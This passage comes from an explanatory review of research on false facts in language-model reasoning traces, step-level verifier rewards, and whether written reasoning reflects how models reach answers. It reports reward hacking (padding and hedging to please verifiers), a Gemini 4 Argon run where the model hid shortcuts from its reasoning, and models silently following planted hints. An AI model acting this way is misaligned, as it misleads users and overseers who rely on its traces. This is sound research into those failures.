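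where std is the standard deviation. A positive advantage makes every token in the trace more likely, and a negative one makes every token less likely. Other terms in the algorithm keep each update small.

Suppose the question is which of Texas and California had more people in 2021, and a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. The mean of the four rewards below is 0.5, and so is their standard deviation:

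| Trace | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Texas 29.53m, California 39.24m, so California | 1 | +1 |
| 2. Texas 19.53m, California 39.24m, so California | 1 | +1 |
| 3. Texas 39.53m, California 39.24m, so Texas | 0 | −1 |
| 4. Texas 29.53m, California 39.24m, so Texas | 0 | −1 |

The false figure in trace 2 becomes more likely, as does the true one in trace 1. The true figures in trace 4 become less likely because a bad inference follows them.

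The effect is larger on hard questions. If only one of eight traces reaches the right answer, its advantage is 2.65, compared with 0.38 for each successful trace when seven do. A false fact in the only successful trace is therefore reinforced about seven times as strongly as one in any of the seven.

*LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training* measured how training affects such facts in six open models with up to 30 billion parameters. The researchers rewarded the models for right answers to trivia questions and to questions about texts the models had studied beforehand. GPT-4.1-mini picked out false facts from traces with right answers and turned each into a multiple-choice question with the false fact as an option. After the training update that rewarded a false fact, the models chose it 4.83 percentage points more often on average. For false facts from questions outside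 the training set, the increase was 0.17 points. The effect was generally strongest on the hardest questions, as the formula predicts.

Retracting a false fact later in the trace didn't help. On the trivia questions, the increase was about 3.8 points for retracted facts and 3.9 points for the others. The models also became less likely to choose "None of the above", by 7.23 points on average. A common penalty for moving too far from the starting model reduced the effect by only about half a point.

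GPT-4.1-mini also decided which facts were false, so some of the facts these figures count as false may have been true. The two groups of facts came from different questions, and training on a question may affect related facts even if the trace never states them. False facts from wrong-answer traces on the same questions would have made a closer comparison.

An answer reward can also make traces worse while improving answers. In *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps*, Nie, Deng and colleagues (2026) trained a DeepSeek model with 1.5 billion parameters using such a reward and tested it on questions about news articles. With training, the share of its answers supported by the articles rose, but the share of traces with no unsupported sentences fell from an already low 6%.

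### Adding a verdict on each step

Li and Ng (2025), in *The Hallucination Dilemma*, add the verifier's verdicts to the reward. Their method, factuality-aware step-wise policy optimization, gives each sentence zⱼ a score f(zⱼ) of 1 if Wikipedia passages entail it, −1 if they contradict it and 0 otherwise. The zero covers remarks such as "Wait". For a trace with *N* sentences, the reward is

R = (1 if the answer is right, otherwise 0) + (1/N) Σⱼ f(zⱼ).

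If the passages give both states' populations, the four traces earn 2, 1.33, −0.33 and 0.33. Their advantages are +1.30, +0.56, −1.30 and −0.56.

Trace 2 is still better than average, so its false figure would still become more likely. Li and Ng therefore adjust the advantage sentence by sentence. It becomes positive for sentences that the evidence entails and negative for those that it contradicts, while its size stays the same:

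| Trace | Texas figure | California figure | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1.30 | +1.30 | +1.30 |
| 2 | −0.56 | +0.56 | +0.56 |
| 3 | −1.30 | +1.30 | −1.30 |
| 4 | +0.56 | +0.56 | −0.56 |

Training now discourages the false figure in trace 2 and reinforces the true figures in trace 4. As a side effect, California's figure gets more reinforcement in trace 3 than in trace 2, although trace 3 is worse.

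Step scores also help when every answer in a group is wrong. An answer reward then gives every trace an advantage of zero, so the model learns nothing from the question. With step scores, the traces can still get different rewards if some contain more true sentences than others.

Li and Ng trained Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 multi-hop questions and 8,000 mathematics problems. Its score on HaluEval, where a model has to pick the correct one of two answers, rose from 48% to 83%. Guessing would give 50%, yet one DeepSeek model in the same comparison scored 11.6%, so the test must measure something besides factual knowledge, perhaps whether the model follows the answer format.

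The method did less well in a later test. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) applied it to Qwen3-4B in *Reasoning Error from Known Fact*. The model scored 54.3% on HaluEval, compared with 51.1% after training with an answer reward alone. Across seven tests of mathematics and factual knowledge, it averaged 43.85% and 43.77% respectively.

### RELIANCE and its classifier

Li and Ng's verifier needs passages to check each sentence against. *Trustworthy Reasoning* (Jiao, Zhang and Li, 2025) presents RELIANCE, whose verifier receives only the question and the trace. To train the verifier, the researchers had DeepSeek-R1 turn about 6,000 Wikipedia texts into questions with worked reasoning. They made false versions by swapping names, dates, places and numbers for random ones of the same type. One swap replaced the poet Adelaide Anne Procter with the actor Gene Wilder but left her dates, 1825 to 1864,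 unchanged.

The researchers fine-tuned small language models to tell the original traces from the altered ones. The best, a Llama model with three billion parameters, classified 97.2% of 1,000 test traces correctly. Since 869 of the traces were altered, a classifier that rejected everything would have scored 86.9%. The Llama model missed 13 altered traces and wrongly rejected 15 of the 131 originals, or 11%.

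This classifier probably doesn't detect models' own errors as well as it detects swaps. Before fine-tuning, the same Llama model scored only 43.4% on the test. Fine-tuning on 6,000 texts probably taught it few facts beyond those in the texts, so most of the improvement likely came from learning to recognize swaps. A random swap often clashes with the details around it, as Gene Wilder does with 1825. Models' own errors tend to be more plausible. For example, a population of 39.53 million for Texas fits its context well, and a classifier without a source can reject it only if it has learned the right figure. Jiao and colleagues tested the classifier on swapped traces but not on models' own errors. They also trained it on whole traces and then used it to judge single steps.

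In an audit of ten models, all since superseded by newer ones, the classifier accepted 83.00% of the steps from Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, 82.57% of those from OpenAI's o1 and 81.93% of those from Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Some of the rejected steps were probably true, given how many original traces the classifier rejected. The ranking is also questionable, because a Qwen model with half a billion parameters scored 73.66%, well above QwQ-32B's 66.01%. The smaller model almost certainly knows fewer facts, so the score seems to depend partly on how a model writes or on how many checkable claims it makes.

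RELIANCE then uses the classifier's verdicts as part of a GRPO reward. The factual part is

R_fact = (steps the classifier accepts) ÷ (steps of acceptable length),

where the numerator also counts only steps of acceptable length. Three other parts reward a final answer that is close in meaning to the reference answer, the correct format and a suitable total length. The table shows the share of steps that passed before and after training:

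| Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, distilled | 42.20% | 92.10% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, with mathematics training | 73.60% | 87.50% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 68.53% | 82.65% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 71.40% | 80.17% |

The headline gain of 49.90 percentage points comes from the first row. But the paper's own classifier supplied both the reward and the test scores, so these numbers show only that the models learned to write steps it accepts. After training, the smallest model passed more often than o1 had in the audit, and more often than the original Wikipedia-based traces, of which the best classifier accepted 88.5%. The comparison with the traces is rough, because a whole trace gives the classifier more to reject than a single step does.

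An experiment that removed parts of the reward has the same limitation. Without the classifier's verdicts, the smallest model scored 43.53%, almost the same as before training. This confirms that the verdicts caused the gain, but not that the steps the classifier accepted were true. The 1.5-billion-parameter model also kept its accuracy on mathematics, science and programming tests (on one mathematics set, it scored 82.42% before training and 83.16% after), but those tests score only the answers.

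The paper includes one example that readers can judge for themselves. When asked about morphine for a vomiting one-year-old, a model first treated it as a suitable drug and calculated a dose. After training, it wrote that it was uncertain and recommended asking a doctor, which is much better advice. However, a classifier trained to detect swapped names is unlikely to reject "I'm not certain", so hedging may also be an easy way to earn the reward. To find out whether RELIANCE makes traces more truthful, people or a verifier with access to sources would have to check traces from before and after training.

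### Training with verdicts based on evidence

Nie and colleagues did use a separate judge, a verifier called HHEM-2.1. Their method, FaithRL, trains small models to answer questions from a supplied passage, and the verifier checks each sentence of the reasoning trace against that passage. If the answer is wrong, every sentence gets −1, including the true ones. If the answer is right, each supported sentence gets +1 and each unsupported one gets −1, before further penalties for repetition.

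When the verifier finds an unsupported sentence during training, FaithRL also cuts the trace just before it and has the model try again from there. The original and new traces share a beginning, so any difference in their rewards comes from what follows. For the 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, training with the full method raised the share of answers supported by the passage from 66.2% to 79.8%, while training without the second attempts raised it to only 67.2%.

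The researchers had Qwen3-32B look for unsupported sentences in the traces for answers about news articles. In the DeepSeek model's traces with right answers, the share of such sentences fell from 21.0% before training to 7.5% afterward. In its traces with wrong answers, the share fell from 40.6% to 13.9%. For Qwen3-1.7B, it fell from 8.3% to 5.4% with right answers and from 19.7% to 11.5% with wrong ones. Because a different model did the scoring, this is better evidence than RELIANCE's, though two automatic judges can still make the same mistakes.

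Some of the comparisons with answer-only training are less convincing. That training lowered the DeepSeek model's average answer score from 44.9% to 38.7%, which is strange because it rewards right answers. This weak baseline makes FaithRL's 62.3% look more impressive than it would against a well-trained model.

In the same month, Gui, Li and colleagues (2026) published a separate method, also called *FaithRL*. It penalizes unsupported steps but still gives credit for valid partial reasoning. They report fewer hallucinations with equal or better answer accuracy.

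Medical questions need a broader check, because a model can cite a true fact that is irrelevant to the patient. In *FaithMed*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained models that search for medical evidence as they reason. Clinicians helped write yes-or-no criteria for good use of evidence, such as whether the model assesses what it has found and applies it to the patient. The researchers reduced the initial 26 criteria to 15 by merging, rewriting or removing those that overlapped or rarely distinguished one reasoning trace from another.

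Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite applies the relevant criteria to each step. The system then compares the step with others that the model wrote after seeing similar evidence, which gives a step advantage. The total is

A = A_answer + 0.05 × A_step.

The verifier's verdicts improved accuracy more when the researchers scored each reasoning step separately than when they combined the verdicts into one score for the whole trace. Across seven sets of medical questions, Qwen3-1.7B reached 41.0% accuracy and Qwen3-4B reached 56.5% when trained with an answer reward alone. With the combined score, accuracy barely changed, at 41.5% and 56.8%. With separate scores for each step, it rose to 47.8% and 61.2%.

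The advantage was smaller for models that had first been trained on good traces from DeepSeek-R1, where step scores added only 1.1 and 2.1 points over an answer reward. Models may therefore be able to learn some of the same things from good examples as from the verdicts.

*PRO-Step* (Kim, Lee and Kim, 2026) uses verdicts to choose training examples. Its verifier, an eight-billion-parameter model, judges both the logic of a step and its support in the retrieved documents. The system explores several possible next steps from the same point and pairs better ones with worse ones. Training then makes the better step in each pair more likely than the worse one. Unlike FaithRL, the system lets a trace continue after a faulty step, since a new search may correct it.

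The table compares each method with training that used only the answers. The models and tests differ, so it can't rank the methods:

| Method | Source of verdicts | Test | Answers only | With verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and Ng | HHEM-2.1 with Wikipedia passages | HaluEval, Qwen3-4B | 51.1% | 54.3% |
| Nie and colleagues | HHEM-2.1 with the supplied passage | Five sets of questions about passages, Qwen3-1.7B | 69.9% | 73.7% |
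| Zhang and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with clinicians' criteria | Seven medical sets, Qwen3-4B | 56.5% | 61.2% |
| Kim and colleagues | Trained verifier with retrieved documents | Five sets of search questions, Qwen2.5-7B | 32.7% | 34.5% |

All four rows measure answers, so they don't show directly whether the steps became more truthful.

### Errors about facts the model knows

A verifier's verdicts can't easily teach a model a fact it has never learned, since a verdict of "false" doesn't include the right answer. But correcting many errors may not require new knowledge. Hu and colleagues examined answers from two versions of Qwen3-4B to 2,500 questions. When an answer was wrong because of a false claim, a larger Qwen model turned that claim into a separate question. In nearly 70% of all the hallucinated samples, the smaller model then answered the separate question correctly. The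 researchers attribute the original errors in these cases to the influence of the surrounding reasoning.

This is similar to the earlier finding that Llama 65B was better at answering check questions than at writing lists. However, the 2,500 questions came from a collection that Hu and colleagues also used for mathematics training, so the share may differ for facts about the world. Rewriting a fact as a question could also give the model a hint.

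If the model often knows the right fact, its other traces can provide the verdict on a step. In Hu and colleagues' method, the model judges whether each other trace in the group supports the step, contradicts it or does neither. Traces with right answers count for more. Steps that agree with the rest of the group then get a larger advantage.

This method requires no sources, but it can reinforce an error that many traces share. If most traces put Texas at 19.53 million, that figure would score high for consistency. Its score would rise further because those traces correctly choose California, and right answers get extra weight. On HaluEval, the method scored 52.4%, better than answer-only training but below the 54.3% for Li and Ng's evidence-based method in the same test.

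Another approach tries to discourage reasoning on questions where it leads to wrong answers. *Mitigating Factual Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models via Mixed-Mode Advantage Regularization* found that writing a reasoning trace corrected Qwen3-8B's answer on 11.74% of trivia questions and made a correct answer wrong on 7.50%. Its method, MARGO, puts answers with and without a trace in the same GRPO group. For example, if one of four answers with a trace is right and three of four direct answers are, scoring the answers with traces as their own group would give the right one an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. In the mixed group, these become +1 and −1, so training encourages reasoning less on that question. But MARGO never checks the trace, so a trace with a false step still earns a full reward if the answer is right.

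### Rewarding whatever the verifier accepts

A verifier's error rate on ordinary traces may not predict its error rate during training. If the verifier wrongly passes a certain kind of sentence, traces that use it get higher rewards, and training makes it more common. A rare verifier error can become frequent through this process, which researchers call reward hacking.

Nie and colleagues saw a mild form of it when their models began to write sentences that the passage supported but that added nothing to the reasoning. In the Texas example, a model could repeat California's population five times and get +1 for each sentence. The researchers therefore added one penalty for sentences that closely resembled an earlier one and another for repeated phrases. For the DeepSeek model, removing the first penalty lowered the average answer score by 1.2 points, and removing the second lowered it by 7.6.

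RELIANCE sets limits on length for a similar reason, since very short steps give the classifier little to reject. Training failed when Jiao and colleagues removed the length reward, removed the format reward, or used the classifier's verdicts alone.

When few reasoning steps are false, most of a verifier's flags can be false alarms, and using its verdicts as a reward would then penalize more true steps than false ones. Random mistakes would partly cancel out over many traces, but if the verifier regularly rejected facts that need two passages to confirm, the model would learn to leave those facts out.

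A test that uses the training verifier can't detect any of this. FaithMed raised the average score on its own criteria by 15.5 points over the same models before training, but the reward was based on those criteria. The exam results are more informative because they are scored against answer keys. To check the traces themselves, researchers need people or a verifier that played no part in the training.

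### When a penalty changes only the text

A model can also avoid a penalty by no longer mentioning what it does. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, published by Google in October 2026, describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61%, but the share that it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Google gives this as an example of why it doesn't penalize what a model writes in its reasoning.

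All the methods above that score steps do that, but a factual penalty differs because a false claim is part of the trace itself, while a shortcut is something the model does that is only described in the trace. If training removes "Texas has 39.53m people" from the trace, nobody can copy the figure into a report, and later steps can't use it. This is an improvement even if nothing else about the model changes.

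A model could avoid the penalty by writing the right population, but it could also write "Both states are large, and Texas is bigger." The false figure may still influence the answer, but the trace now has one false claim instead of two and no longer shows which figure was wrong. A vague trace may therefore earn a better score and be harder to correct. Hedging has the same effect if the verifier treats "Texas may have about 39m people" as neither true nor false.

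A penalty could also discourage useful corrections. In the trace that began with "maybe 25m", the model dropped its guess in the next sentence. If training penalizes every false guess, the model may stop trying out ideas and rejecting them. But the model may memorize retracted guesses if training doesn't penalize them, as the experiment on memorized hallucinations found. The researchers who ran that experiment consider this an open problem.

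Some evidence suggests that factual rewards change more than a model's wording. Nie and colleagues had GPT-5.2 write new questions based on unsupported statements in a model's old traces. They kept the questions that the model most often got wrong, so its own score was bound to be low. The passage given with each question supported 40.5% of the original DeepSeek model's answers, 52.9% after answer-only training and 65.5% after FaithRL. If FaithRL had only taught the model to hide its misreadings, it should not have done so much better than answer-only training. But the model could read the passage as it answered, so the result doesn't show whether the training also corrects false facts that a model has stored.

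To test that, researchers could list the false facts that disappear from a model's traces during training and ask the model about each one separately, without a passage. If it still chose the old figure for Texas, training would have removed the false sentence from its traces without correcting the model's error. The multiple-choice questions from the memorization study would work for this, but that study used them only on models trained with an answer reward.

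## Does a trace that passes the check show how the model reached its answer?

A trace can pass every check of its facts and logic without being the reason for the answer. In one experiment, *Would this change your answer?* (2026) found that the open model Qwen3-8B chose the cartoon *Phineas and Ferb* from a list mainly because of its position, not its fame. The model picked it in all 30 responses when it came first in the list, but in only 4 of 30 when it came last. A search could confirm that the cartoon is famous, but it couldn't reveal the effect of the list order.

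Comparing the trace with the answer doesn't show how the model reached that answer either, because an invented justification usually agrees with it too. So researchers rely on experiments that change the prompt or the trace.

### Planting a hint in the prompt

*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes an influential early test by Turpin and colleagues, from *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). Turpin's team reordered the multiple-choice options in a prompt so that the correct option was always in the same position. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose that position even when it was wrong, and accuracy fell by as much as 36%. The traces never mentioned the pattern and gave other reasons for the wrong answers.

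Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) tested reasoning models with six kinds of hint. When a hint changed the answer, the reasoning trace showed that the model had used it in about 25% of cases for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and about 39% for DeepSeek-R1.

Barez and colleagues also describe an experiment in which the prompt contained a trigonometry problem and a hint that the answer was 4. The model wrote out a derivation in which a cosine came to 0.8, and it ended with 4. An analysis of its internal computations showed that it had worked backward from the hint to get 0.8. A verifier that recalculated the cosine might have caught this, but it would have found no error if the hinted answer had been right and the steps valid.

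In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave similar hints to 12 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Each hint pointed to a wrong answer on a multiple-choice question, for example by attributing that answer to a Stanford professor. In 10,276 runs, the model switched to the hinted answer. Claude Sonnet 4 classified the trace as acknowledging the hint in 69.7% of the cases it assessed, from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The rate was 79.4% when the hint was a supposed leak of the answer key, but only 35.5% when it was a claim about the model's own earlier answer.

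DeepSeek-R1's rate was 74.8%, almost double Anthropic's figure. Young suggests that the hints were more explicit, the judge was more lenient, and the model may have changed since the earlier test. The rate depends on the judge. For the professor hints, Claude Sonnet 4 gave an average rate of 53.9%, while a method that first searched for keywords gave 97.3%. The keyword search accepted any mention of the professor, whereas Claude had to decide whether the reasoning relied on the hint. These rates can therefore be used to compare models within a study, but not to estimate how often traces in general leave out the real reason.

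Young also cites a study of logic puzzles in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. If this holds more widely, it is a problem for fact-checking, because helpful hints lead to right answers, and traces with right answers are more likely to pass.

### Does leaving out a hint make a trace unfaithful?

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue that a trace may be incomplete rather than unfaithful when it omits a hint. A model's computation involves many parts of its network at once, so a written account has to leave things out.

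Researchers gave hints to three small models. When a hint changed the answer, at least 80% of the traces did not mention it. They then replaced each of these traces with three dots. In many settings, more than 20% of the answers changed, and in one setting 60% did. Some traces therefore contributed to the answer even though they omitted the hint.

Zaman and Srivastava also sampled more traces for each question. With the professor hint, the chance that at least one of 16 traces mentioned it was close to 90% for Gemma 3 4B, but below 50% for the two Llama models. Extra samples made little difference for hints in the question's metadata or marked with black squares. Zaman and Srivastava interpret the increase for the professor hint as a sign that the traces are incomplete. But a user normally sees only one trace, and a verifier can't check a reason missing from that trace, even if another sample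 mentions it.

### Cutting or altering the trace

Other experiments keep the question the same and change the trace. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, tested a model with 175 billion parameters on eight sets of multiple-choice questions. They cut each trace off after each sentence in turn and had the model answer from what remained. On three sets of school science questions, the trace changed the answer less than 10% of the time. On AQuA, a set of algebra problems, it changed the answer more than 60% of the time.

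The researchers also inserted mistakes into traces and let the model continue. In one problem, 30% of a population owned a television, and 24% of those owners had at least four. The original trace correctly multiplied the two figures to get 7.2%. The model was clearly using this trace, because changing 24% to 20% led it to calculate 6%, which wasn't one of the options, and choose 4.67%.

How much the model relied on its trace had little to do with how much the trace improved accuracy. On LogiQA, a set of logic questions, writing a trace raised accuracy by only one percentage point, but cutting it changed the answers more than on any other set except AQuA. Rewording the traces made little difference, which suggests that their phrasing didn't carry hidden useful information. Replacing the traces with dots gave no gain over having no trace, unlike in the filler test on Gemini-2.5-Flash.

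Lanham and colleagues found that, on most tasks, larger models relied less on their traces. One likely reason is that larger models can more often answer without a trace. A trace may therefore explain the answer better when the question is hard for the model.

Both kinds of result can mislead. A model can lose a step it was using and still answer correctly because, as Barez and colleagues point out, it may have several routes to the same answer. The answer may also change only because the edited trace is so unlike the model's normal text.

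Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, tried to avoid the second problem by changing the model's internal state instead of the text. They had two small Qwen3 models look up series of made-up facts, each leading to the next, and write down every intermediate result. They then replaced the model's internal representation of one result with that of a different result. If the model used the step, its answer should change to the one that follows from the replacement.

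For Qwen3-4B, this happened in 76.9% of cases. Editing the text of the same steps produced the predicted answer in 88.2% of cases, so the researchers conclude that text editing overstates how much models rely on what they write. But replacing the representation of the original fact in the prompt changed the answer only 83% of the time, so part of the difference may come from the limits of their method. For Qwen3-1.7B, the rate fell from 68% on two-step questions to 30% on six-step ones, so small models may stop using their written steps on harder questions. Lanham and colleagues' results suggest the opposite. The task, looking up made-up facts, is also much simpler than ordinary reasoning.

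### Training that rewards only the answer

An outcome reward does not directly train a model to use its trace. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) measured how traces change during training with such rewards. In their main experiments, they trained Qwen2.5-3B separately on each of 40 types of problem, including puzzles.

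The first of their two measures, causal importance of reasoning, compares the model's confidence in its final answer before and after it has the whole trace. For a trace of *T* tokens,

CIR = (1/T) Σₖ JS(pₖ, p_T),

where pₖ is the probability of the final answer after the first *k* tokens, and p_T is the probability after all of them. JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when the two probabilities are equal and grows as they move apart. If a model would answer "California" with a probability of 0.95 before writing anything and 0.96 at the end, its CIR is likely to be close to zero.

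The other measure, sufficiency of reasoning (SR), tests whether the trace is clear enough to point to an answer. The researchers remove the answer from the trace and give the rest to another model, GPT-4o-mini, once with the question and once without it. SR is 1 if GPT-4o-mini gives the same answer both times, and 0 otherwise. SR doesn't test whether the trace is true, so a clear trace built on a false population figure could lead to the same wrong answer both times and score 1.

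During training, CIR fell on 19 of the 40 tasks and SR on 17. Both rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 percentage points. On a matrix task, accuracy could improve while the traces shrank to general plans without intermediate results. Such a plan contains almost nothing false, so it could easily pass a fact check.

The researchers also trained models to answer without writing a trace. On tasks where both measures had ended below 0.15, these models did about as well as those trained to reason, with accuracy about five points higher on average. On the other tasks, training with reasoning gave an 18-point advantage. This supports the view that the low-scoring traces contributed little to the models' answers.

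Two changes to the training improved these scores. On eight tasks with low scores, the researchers first trained the model on 64 example traces per task from a stronger model, o3-mini. After reinforcement learning, CIR was about 0.4 and SR about 0.65, compared with about 0.05 and less than 0.1 without the examples. Adding either measure to the reward also generally raised both, with little effect on accuracy. The gains remained when the researchers removed repetitions of the question from the traces, which could have raised SR.

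These results show that better answers aren't evidence of more informative reasoning, but they come from small models solving artificial problems, so they don't show how often current leading models ignore their traces. Rewards that target the text can cause a different problem. In the Gemini 4 Argon run, a penalty on written reasoning caused the model to leave more shortcuts unmentioned.

### Is it still worth checking the facts?

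One could conclude that fact-checking a trace is pointless if the written steps didn't produce the answer, because the check would test only an explanation the model generated. The real cause might be a hint, a bias or a memorized answer, and no source would reveal it.

Barez and colleagues take a more moderate position, recommending traces for communication and monitoring but not as explanations without further tests. Many researchers do treat traces as explanations. Barez and colleagues used GPT-4o to classify 1,000 papers from 2024 and 2025, and estimated that 21.7% relied on traces to show how a model worked. Among medical papers, 14 of 35 did.

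In an example from their paper, Claude 3.5 Haiku calculated 36 + 59 partly by combining rough estimates of the numbers, but when asked for its method, it described adding the digits and carrying the one. That description doesn't fully explain how the model got 95, so it is a poor guide to how the model will handle other sums. But it does prove that 95 is correct, because an answer that follows from true premises is correct however the model found it.

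This defense is weaker when the facts support an answer without proving it. Suppose a user asks whether to move to Texas or California and mentions that a friend recommends Texas. The model could choose Texas because of the friend, then list five true advantages of Texas and none of California. A verifier would pass every claim, but the user would still be deciding from a biased list. Fact-checking also can't establish that a hiring or lending system ignored an applicant's race, because race may have influenced the decision without appearing in the trace.

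Readers also rely on the reasons stated in a trace. A doctor may act on a drug interaction it describes, so checking that claim can prevent harm even if the model didn't use it to reach its answer.

A refuted premise can also be a sign that the answer is wrong, even if it didn't cause the error. But Gekhman and colleagues found only a modest link between false facts and wrong answers to the same question, so a refuted premise is a reason to check the answer but not enough to reject it.

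*CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025), by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, concludes that traces might contain enough information for developers to monitor models. It suggests thinking of a trace as a scratchpad that helps a model with long or complicated tasks, not as a full account of its reasoning. This supports reading traces for signs of misbehavior, but it doesn't make their factual claims reliable.

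Correcting a false premise in a trace changes the answer only if the model uses the correction. *When Reasoning Traces Conflict with Evidence* (2026) found that how much an answer depends on its trace doesn't reveal how the model will respond when verified evidence contradicts that trace. A system that corrects a trace therefore has to check the new answer too.

### Full, summarized and hidden traces

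All of this depends on what the provider shows. Yu and colleagues, in their survey of hallucinations, distinguish between access to a full trace, a summary and no trace at all. The table applies this distinction to the main checks:

| Check | Full trace | Summary | No trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the answer true? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Are the claims in the reasoning true? | Yes | Only those in the summary | No |
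| Which step went wrong? | Often | Only if the summary includes it | No |
| Does the answer match the reasoning? | Yes | Only as far as the summary shows | No |
| Does a planted hint change the answer? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Does altering a step change the answer? | Only if the user can edit the trace | No | No |

"Yes" means that the check is possible, provided there is enough evidence.

Suppose a model wrongly answers that Texas had more people than California in 2021, and the summary of its reasoning includes only the fact that it compared the two populations. The error could be in a figure or in the comparison, but readers can't tell which because the summary omits those steps.

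Anthropic offers no setting that returns the full, raw trace of its current models, according to *Thinking*, a page in its developer documentation. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 return no readable reasoning by default, but developers can request a summary. A request that tries to get the model to reveal its internal reasoning in the answer may be refused. By contrast, users can run open-weight models themselves and read everything the models write.

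A different model writes Anthropic's summaries, and it may add a false claim that wasn't in the original trace or leave out a hint that the trace mentioned. Developers have to send the reasoning back unchanged when a conversation continues, and when the reasoning is hidden, the system ignores any text they add to it. They therefore can't run the editing experiments that researchers use on open models.

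Hiding the trace can also remove evidence about what influenced an answer. Young searched his results for keywords and found that about 87.5% of traces mentioned the hint, compared with about 28.6% of final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and zero. Young suggests that models suppress the information, but they may leave it out because the question asks only for an answer. A user who sees only the answer will usually not learn about the hint. The user can ask for sources and check whether they support the answer, but those sources may have played no part in producing it.
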